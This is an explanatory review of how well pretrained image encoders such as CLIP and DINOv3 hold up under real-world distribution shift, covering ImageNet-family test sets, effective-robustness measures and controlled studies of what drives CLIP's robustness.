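# Robustness of pretrained vision representations to real-world image shift, and transfer from synthetic to real images

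## Pretrained image features, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Image-recognition systems usually start from a neural network already trained on a large collection of other images. This network, called the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers. The system then uses the list, instead of the pixels, for a task such as naming the animal in a photograph or finding a tumour in a scan. Researchers call the list a representation, an embedding or features. Robustness means how well the features keep working when the images a system is used on differ from those it was trained on, for example because they come from a new camera or another hospital, were taken in fog, or are drawings instead of photographs. A related question is whether an encoder trained on synthetic images, such as scenes from a graphics engine or pictures from a text-to-image model, still works on real photographs.

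In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large encoders, including models from OpenAI and Meta, on images altered by nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. These fairly small edits changed the embeddings and lowered accuracy on the tasks that used them.

### How an encoder learns

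Pretraining is the training an encoder gets before it is used for a particular task. The three main ways to pretrain differ in where the correct answers come from.

Pretrained image features traditionally come from training on class labels. People sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, and a network is trained to predict the right category for each one. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose usual training set holds 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing the network's last layer, which produces one score per class, leaves an encoder. However, the fixed list limits what the network can learn from the labels, and every new concept needs new labelled images.

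Captions are a looser kind of label, but they are plentiful on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs (the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows) and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step includes more than a billion false pairs. The team settled on matching for speed. In early trials, a model that predicted captions word by word learned the ImageNet classes three times more slowly than one that predicted only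 which words a caption contained, and matching was four times faster again.

Self-supervised training uses no labels or captions. *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a comparison of encoders for recognising marine species, describes how Meta's DINOv2 encoder was trained this way on a curated set of 142 million images. The network learns to produce consistent representations of differently altered views of the same image. It could do this by giving the same output for every image, so methods of this family include additional mechanisms to prevent such a collapse. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to a network of 7 billion parameters. Other self-supervised methods hide patches of an image and train the network to fill them in.

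### How people use one

A linear probe is a single linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. It scores each class with a weighted sum of those features. Because the classifier is simple, its results mostly reflect the features. To test DINOv3 under shift, Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on ImageNet's training photographs, chose its settings on ImageNet's validation photographs, and then applied it unchanged to other test sets.

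A probe result reflects the features of only one layer, normally the last. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports probes at every depth of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together. The last layer did well on flower photographs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images. On images with altered contrast or speckle noise, the middle layers became increasingly useful. The study used one fairly small network, with 86 million parameters, and ordered the datasets by "shift" using a rough proxy, the network's accuracy after fine-tuning on each. Still, a weak probe result does not prove that the information is missing from the encoder.

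Fine-tuning continues training the encoder's own weights on the new task. According to *How many labels do you need?*, starting from ImageNet weights and fine-tuning on the user's own data is standard practice in applied marine imaging. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the new task, but it also changes the features, so a fine-tuned encoder is strictly a different encoder from the one released.

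Zero-shot classification involves no training on the task at all. The user writes a short description of each class, say "an image of a lion", and the text encoder turns each description into a list of numbers. The class whose list lies closest to the image's list wins. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write the score of class k for an image x as

score of k = (1/τ) · cos[ image encoder(x), text encoder(description of k) ],

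where τ is a scaling constant fixed during pretraining. For a given set of descriptions this is again a linear classifier on the (length-normalised) image features. The difference from a probe is that the text encoder supplies the weights, where a probe learns them from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million photographs that had trained it. An encoder with no text partner, such as DINOv2, cannot be used this way on its own.

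One encoder can therefore have several robustness figures, depending on whether someone probed it, fine-tuned it or used it zero-shot.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. If x is an image and y is its correct label, the training examples come from a joint distribution p(x, y) and the examples in use come from a different one, q(x, y). Images from the training source are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. Since p(x, y) can be factored as either p(x) p(y | x) or p(y) p(x | y), one factor can change while the other stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main types of shift in these terms, and the section *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives everyday examples.

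Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. For example, the same soft drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so the correct label depends on the region.

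In practice, different kinds of shift usually occur together. A new hospital may have a different scanner, a different mix of patients and different diagnostic habits. Another kind, sub-population shift, occurs when only the proportions of the groups in the data change.

Handling distribution shift requires some assumption about what stays fixed. In the textbook's example, every cat is suddenly called a dog and every dog a cat, while the images stay the same. No classifier could detect the switch from the images, so none could remain accurate. The robustness tests below change the images but keep the meaning of the labels, so they are closest to covariate shift.

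### Natural and constructed shifts, and the ImageNet family of tests

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural shifts from constructed ones. A natural shift uses unmodified images collected in a different way or from a different place. A constructed shift comes from altering images on purpose, for instance by adding noise or simulated fog. (The paper calls constructed shifts "synthetic", which could be confused with synthetic training images.) Experimenters can easily apply a constructed shift to any image and set its strength exactly. Natural shifts are closer to what a deployed system will face, but nobody can say precisely what changed. Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to the other.

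Most of the tests use ImageNet's classes, so an ImageNet classifier can be evaluated on them without retraining. The last column of the table gives the DINOv3 linear probe's scores, to indicate how well a strong frozen encoder performed in 2025.

| Test set | What it contains | DINOv3 probe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | The ordinary test photographs | 88.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure | 81.4% |
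| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in a variety of scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet's | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong; 200 classes | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches and line drawings | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary test images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage | 19.6 (an error score: lower is better) |

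In the table, DINOv3 scores higher on the cartoons and sculptures in ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because ImageNet-R covers only a fifth of the ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each model on ordinary photographs of only the classes in the shifted set, but not every paper does.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular network misclassified, so it is hard for that network by design and may be much easier for later networks. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are hard to classify as either natural or constructed shifts. Nobody altered the images, and most papers count them as natural, but switching from photographs to pencil drawings is a much larger change than switching photographers.

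ImageNetV2 looks like the mildest shift of the set, but *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that ImageNet models of the time typically lost 12 percentage points on it. The drop is telling because people classify its photographs about as accurately as the originals, so a model at 75% on ImageNet ought to stay at 75%.

### Three measures of robustness

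Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images by one percentage point, but the first loses less accuracy under the shift (5 points rather than 14).

The simplest measure of lost accuracy is the raw drop, which is ordinary accuracy minus shifted accuracy. It is 5 points for the first model and 14 for the second. Retained accuracy is shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which gives 94% (75/80) for the first model and 84% (76/90) for the second. The first model does better on both measures here, but the two measures can rank models differently. If one hypothetical model falls from 40% to 36% and another from 90% to 84%, the first has the smaller drop (4 points against 6) but also retains a smaller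 share of its accuracy (90% against 93%).

Both figures have a deeper fault, which is that they vary with ordinary accuracy even among models with nothing special about them. More accurate models generally do better on shifted images too, and a useful measure of robustness should take that expected gain out. This is the purpose of effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues define as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

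Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one, and β the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model that scores acc₁. To find β, one plots many standard models and fits a straight line, after a logit transform of both accuracies:

logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) ).

The logit transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point of accuracy is harder to gain, and in practice the models then fall close to a line. The line gives a predicted logit, which the inverse transform converts back to a percentage. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

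In an example with invented values, the fitted line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5, and the model has 80% ordinary accuracy.

1. logit(0.80) = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386.
2. The line predicts 1 × 1.386 − 0.5 = 0.886.
3. Transforming back, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.886)) = 0.708, a predicted shifted accuracy of 70.8%.
4. If the model in fact scores 75%, its effective robustness is 75 − 70.8 = 4.2 points.

On the same line, a model at 90% should reach 84.5%. The second model in the opening example reached 76%, so its effective robustness would be −8.5 points.

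The invented line also makes the fault in the simpler measures visible. All three models below sit exactly on it.

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Raw drop | Retained accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 points | 76% | 0 |
| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 points | 89% | 0 |
| 90% | 84.5% | 5.5 points | 94% | 0 |

The last model looks far more robust than the first when measured by the drop in accuracy or the share of accuracy retained, although both models' accuracy under shift is just what their ordinary accuracy predicts.

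Lines fitted to real models often predict a larger drop in accuracy. Crabbé and colleagues averaged accuracy over five shifted sets (all those in the table of tests except ImageNet-C) and fitted a line with a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99 among the reference models. This line predicts only about 39% accuracy under shift for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet. A vision transformer they trained on ImageNet labels came close to the prediction, with 80% on ImageNet and 41% under shift. OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture, used zero-shot, scored 68% and 60%. The line predicts about 29% under shift for CLIP, so its effective robustness is about 31 points.

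### What effective robustness leaves out

A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly on shifted images. Suppose a training trick lowers the invented model's standard accuracy from 80% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 70.8% to 55%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 47.6%, so the model's effective robustness is +7.4 points, yet it gets far more shifted images wrong than before. To catch this, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the shifted accuracy with the trick minus the shifted accuracy without it, which here is −15.8 points. They ask for both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

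The measure also depends on how well the line fits the trend. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) gathers results from nearly 1,000 models and finds that on many common shifts the trend bends as training sets grow and accuracies rise. If a strong model is compared with a straight line fitted to weaker ones, part of its score may come from this bend. ImageNet-A is a bad case because its filtering puts a sharp kink in the trend, so some studies leave it out.

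A more serious difficulty is deciding which test set counts as ordinary. ImageNet is the obvious choice for a network trained on it, but CLIP never trained on ImageNet as such. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show that the choice can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models mostly did when that set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a test set that does not match its training data, so the line predicts too low a score for it on the shifted test, and the difference is mistaken for robustness.

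Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies at once, x on one set and y on the other:

logit(β(x, y)) = a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c.

The advantage of CLIP-like models shrinks when it is measured against this fitted plane instead of a line. The YFCC test labels are noisier than ImageNet's because they came from automatically matching captions to class names. Even so, the reversal is a good reason not to attribute CLIP's 31 points to the encoder alone. Part of that figure comes from using ImageNet as the reference for a model that did not train on it.

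Finally, papers use the name "effective robustness" for different quantities, and the choice can reverse a finding. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses it for retained accuracy, which is shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes that this departs from the definition of Taori and colleagues. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy the attention maps of a pretrained one (the record of which image patches the network draws on) and tested whether the runs that trained longer were more robust. The correlation between training length and robustness was +0.98 when robustness was measured by the ratio, but between −0.56 and −0.85 when it was measured by distance from a fitted line, depending on which models were used to fit the line. The line is uncertain because it rests on at most 24 models with ordinary accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%,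 but the correlation was negative for every workable choice of models. Longer training raised accuracy on the shifted images, but by less than the gain in ordinary accuracy predicted.

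## Comparisons of many trained models on new test photographs

A simple way to measure robustness is to collect new photographs and run existing models on them. This requires no training, so one team can compare hundreds of models, including those released without their training images.

### ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

By 2019 researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same ImageNet validation photographs for almost ten years. Many had tuned their models on them, so the published accuracies might have been too high. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new set of test photographs. They used pictures uploaded in about the same years to Flickr, which had also been a source for ImageNet. As in the original project, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 candidate pictures and selected those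 that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its "selection frequency" is the share who selected it. The main version of the new set, ImageNetV2, has ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, chosen so that their selection frequencies match those of the original photographs.

Every model was less accurate on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point.

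Years of tuning on the old photographs do not explain the drops well either. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact the models kept almost the same order, and the better ones lost slightly less:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

On this line, a model at 60% loses 13.6 points and a model at 80% loses 11.4. (A kind of overfitting that cost every model the same amount would escape this test, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.)

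"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder than the originals. The paper also tested models on two more sets drawn from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that workers had selected more often. The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the main set and 0.85 and 0.93 in the other two. Compared with the original photographs, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively. All three sets came from Flickr and had correct labels, yet the choice of pictures moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread among all the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet in the study. It is still unclear what made the main set hard. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by that measure the main set should have been slightly easier.

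Recht and colleagues also suggest how such different networks could end up on one line, though they present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

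accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides (the probit transform, which stretches the scale much as the logit does) leaves something that rises in a straight line with skill. This holds for both test sets, so their transformed accuracies also lie on a line when plotted against each other:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1),  v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

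If both sets have σ = 1 and the new photographs are harder by half a unit, then u = 1 and v = −0.35. A classifier with 80% accuracy should then fall to 68.7%, and one with 60% accuracy to 46.0%. The measured line gives 68.6% and 46.4%. These values were chosen to fit the line, so the agreement is not evidence for the model. But it shows that a small, uniform increase in difficulty would be enough to produce the whole pattern.

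ObjectNet deliberately differs much more from ImageNet. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them how to turn each object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. Classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. According to Taori and colleagues, a later check found problems with some of ObjectNet's labels, but a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

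### Two hundred models, one line

Researchers had proposed many methods for making classifiers robust, but had mostly tested them on artificially altered images. Taori and colleagues tested whether the methods also worked on new photographs. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The classifiers included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used some robustness method, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set.

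On the natural shifts, a fitted line predicted shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy very well. Its r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. For most of the robustness methods, effective robustness (the distance above this line) was close to zero.

The main exceptions were some of the models trained on more data. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had the highest effective robustness, at 2.1 points. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images from a private Google collection, reached 1.1 points: its accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 points predicted by the line. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million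 images gained nothing (−0.23 points). The quantity of data is a poor guide to robustness, because the largest gain came from by far the smallest of these collections and two networks trained on the same images had different results.

Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet with as few as 1/32 of the images or 125 of the classes. The networks became less accurate but stayed on the line. This is the most controlled evidence in the study, but it covers only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and more data might help only beyond that size.

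Effective robustness was higher on the paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet-R than these small gains on photographs. It reached 29.1 points among the models with extra data and 22.7 points for a network trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training). On video, adversarially trained networks were more consistent than others across nearly identical frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. However, the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

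The pattern was different again on ImageNet-A, where models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to select its photographs scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among models more accurate than that ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later models were quickly closing the gap between their ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy, but progress on ImageNetV2 was slow.

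Robustness to altered images was a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs. Excluding ordinary models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions (noise, blur, simulated weather) and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but training a model on them did not make it more robust on the new photographs. Altered images can still help predict which pictures a given model will get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 classifiers and used responses to corruptions to pick the riskiest 20% of images. These contained 67% of the failures that occurred when the images were mildly degraded by photographing them off a screen.

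### Where the line breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, to find out how general the pattern was. On a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, a line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Making a network larger, stopping its training early or training it on 1% of the data moved it along the line but not off it. A similar line appeared for satellite images taken in later years (R² = 0.98).

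The correlation did not appear everywhere. On slides of breast tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The correlation was also poor on CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise added.

Miller and colleagues explain the noise result with a simplified model of a shift. The two classes are round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. They prove that for any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

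Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so the random movement hardly affects any of them. What remains is the change in distance and spread, which affects all the classifiers in the same way.

Under the model, the line should hold if a shift rescales the clouds, and may break if it changes their shape. Plain Gaussian noise changes their shape because it spreads equally in every direction, while real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this by generating noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, which raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93.

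Under some conditions the correlation can reverse, so that models that are more accurate on ordinary images do worse on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are parts of the input unrelated to the class. The paper also proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under such conditions. A user who picks the most accurate model on ordinary images is therefore relying on a correlation that holds for many shifts but may not hold for a new one.

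The simplified model also allows for exceptions among pretrained networks. The proof requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift, and a network that has already seen images like the shifted ones does not meet that condition.

### CLIP as an exception

When Radford and colleagues released CLIP in 2021, they compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels. Their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, matched the ResNet's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. It scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2, against 64.3% for the ResNet. The differences were far larger on ImageNet-R (88.9% against 37.7%) and ImageNet-A (77.1% against 2.7%). These gains looked different in kind from those in an earlier study, where the best models gained about two points on new photographs.

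The same year, Miller and colleagues tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training, which is possible because ImageNet's classes cover CIFAR-10's. These classifiers also rose above the usual line, losing less accuracy between the old CIFAR-10 test set and its remake, even though they had never been trained on captions. Two CLIP models rose above the line by a smaller amount. So at least some of a zero-shot model's apparent robustness comes from not having trained on data from the same source as the ordinary test set, which means it has no advantage on that test set to lose.

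Shi and colleagues quantified this effect with the method described in the previous section, predicting accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on two ordinary test sets instead of one. The two sets came from ImageNet and from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Among 107 models trained on one or both sources, the fit explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy when it used ImageNet accuracy alone and 98% when it used both accuracies. Average effective robustness over four shifted sets changed as follows.

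| Models | Measured against ImageNet only | Measured against both |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.1 points | 0.0 |
| CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images | +6.0 points | 0.0 |
| Larger public CLIP models trained on LAION | +22.6 points | +1.3 points |

The larger models are the better test of the prediction because Shi and colleagues did not use them to fit it. For these models, the gap on ImageNet-R shrank from 39.8 points to 7.5. On ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, they scored slightly below the prediction.

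This is strong evidence that models with CLIP-style training still follow the usual relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, and that CLIP does not generalise unusually well from what it has seen. LAION contains a wide variety of web images, so a model that does well on a LAION test set has probably learned to recognise things in many styles, and the correction subtracts that ability. Someone choosing an encoder for drawings would still want the model with the higher uncorrected accuracy on sketches.

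### A test built against CLIP

The standard tests may also favour CLIP because of how they were built. ImageNet-A, for instance, contains photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces CounterAnimal, a test set that targets CLIP's own shortcuts.

To build the dataset, researchers downloaded several hundred recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed the unclear ones and labelled each background by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION images and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. For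 example, the model correctly identified 97.6% of polar bears on snow (easy) and 70.9% of those on grass (hard). The finished dataset has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000 photographs.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to build the test) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp (filtered web data) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
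| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The model used to select the photographs naturally does worst, so it is more informative to compare other models with similar scores on the easy photographs. OpenAI's CLIP and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 score within half a point of each other on the easy photographs, but the ImageNet model is almost five points ahead on the hard ones. CLIP has no advantage in this test and is usually at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy, and that carefully filtered training sets helped but larger ones did not consistently do so. The DataComp model trails ConvNeXt-L by only 1.6 points.

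The ImageNet models tested all lost accuracy too, so it would be wrong to conclude that ImageNet models ignore backgrounds. Wang and colleagues deliberately selected photographs with a CLIP model, which biases the comparison against other CLIP models, much as ImageNet-A is biased against the ResNet-50 used to select its images. Their results are best read as showing that the ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models depends on which model's mistakes were used to choose the test photographs.

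It is also uncertain whether backgrounds cause the drop. People photograph bears on snow and bears on grass from different distances and angles, and the two groups of photographs may differ in other ways too. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For two strong models, the gap between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points, so the background could not be the whole reason for it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species.

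According to *From What to How* (2025), CLIP models are less easily misled by spurious visual cues than linear classifiers are, but do much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing in the image. Ordinary photographs of animals would mostly not reveal these two weaknesses of zero-shot use.

### Encoders of 2025 on the same tests

Siméoni and colleagues published scores for several recent encoders when they introduced DINOv3 in August 2025. They trained a linear probe on ImageNet for each encoder. Two of the main competing models were Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, which both learned from captions, as CLIP did. The table lists the 2025 scores beside those that Radford and colleagues reported for ResNet-101 and CLIP in 2021. The number in brackets is how many points each score falls below the model's ImageNet accuracy.

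| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet labels | 76.2% | 64.3% (11.9) | 32.6% (43.6) | 25.2% (51.0) |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% (6.1) | 72.3% (3.9) | 60.2% (16.0) |
| DINOv2, probe | 87.3% | 79.5% (7.8) | 66.4% (20.9) | 65.4% (21.9) |
| SigLIP 2, probe | 89.1% | 81.6% (7.5) | 78.6% (10.5) | 71.8% (17.3) |
| Perception Encoder, probe | 89.3% | 81.6% (7.7) | 80.2% (9.1) | 71.9% (17.4) |
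| DINOv3, probe | 88.4% | 81.4% (7.0) | 79.0% (9.4) | 71.3% (17.1) |

The three strongest encoders lose accuracy relative to ImageNet, but their drops are only about 60% as large as the ResNet-101's on ImageNetV2, a little over a fifth as large on ObjectNet and a third as large on ImageNet-Sketch. The ObjectNet figures are rough because the test covers only 113 of ImageNet's classes, while the ImageNet column covers all 1,000. On ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-101 got almost everything wrong, the three encoders score between 84.6% and 89.0%.

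Much of the improvement on ImageNetV2 is what higher ImageNet accuracy alone would bring. EfficientNet-L2 has about the same ImageNet accuracy as DINOv3, and it lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the 2020 line predicted a loss of 8.6. DINOv3 loses 7.0. On this shift, the mildest, five years of larger encoders have therefore added about half a point of robustness beyond the gain in accuracy. Progress on ObjectNet and on drawings is much greater.

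The bracketed numbers also make the 2021 CLIP model look more robust than its successors, although SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3 classify more images correctly on every test in the table. The probes are probably part of the reason. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with and without their usual context, and found that CLIP's effective robustness fell sharply when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet replaced the text descriptions. Such a classifier raises accuracy more on ImageNet than elsewhere. Of the three newer models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder can be used zero-shot, and might therefore show smaller gaps that way.

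### Many differences at once

Comparing finished models can show that one is more robust than another, but seldom why. DINOv3 scores almost 13 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, but it is a larger network trained on more images with a revised method. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Web-DINO, another self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters, reaches only 69.7%. The images and the method could also contribute, and the scores cannot separate their effects. The scores also cannot show whether captions matter. DINOv3 learned without captions and does about as well as the best encoders that used them, but it differs from those encoders in nearly every other way too.

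The training images are also often secret. Google has not released the 300 million images behind EfficientNet-L2, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million. The usual test sets have been public for years, and many contain kinds of images common on the web. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch could mean that an encoder recognises objects in an unfamiliar style, or that it trained on many sketches. Shi and colleagues point out that their correction needs an ordinary test set drawn from each model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it fully to the original CLIP.

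## Experiments that control what a model saw in pretraining

To find out why broad pretraining helps, researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time. This is expensive, so most of the experiments below use fairly small networks and far fewer images than OpenAI's 400 million. Many of the resulting models have low accuracy, and the differences between them matter more than their individual scores.

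### Data, captions and training method

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in several ways at once. It trained on more images and different ones, learned from captions, used a contrastive loss (which trains the model to tell true image-caption pairs from false ones), and classified images by comparing them with text descriptions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, examines these possible causes of its robustness one by one.

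The number of images was the easiest factor to rule out, because models trained on a random fraction of a dataset stay on the same line as models trained on all of it.

Testing the effect of captions required images that had both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 of them back to the site and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on these photographs, either with the captions, as in CLIP, or with the class labels. On most natural shifts both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

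A further experiment instead removed the language from YFCC-15M, a captioned dataset that does produce robust CLIP models. The team took a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. To get class labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 11% of images whose caption named exactly one class. After fine-tuning on these images, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

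The wording of the text descriptions made no real difference either. Some of the more than a hundred variants raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images alone also showed little or no effective robustness.

That left the choice of training images, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from their greater diversity. The evidence that captions contributed little is stronger than the evidence that the images mattered, because models trained on the same images with and without captions share any bias from using ImageNet as the ordinary test set. Models trained on YFCC and ImageNet images may not share that bias, and Shi and colleagues later reversed the finding that YFCC images produce more robust models by changing the ordinary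 test set. Fang and colleagues also never varied diversity by itself, so they were guessing that it was the property of the images that mattered.

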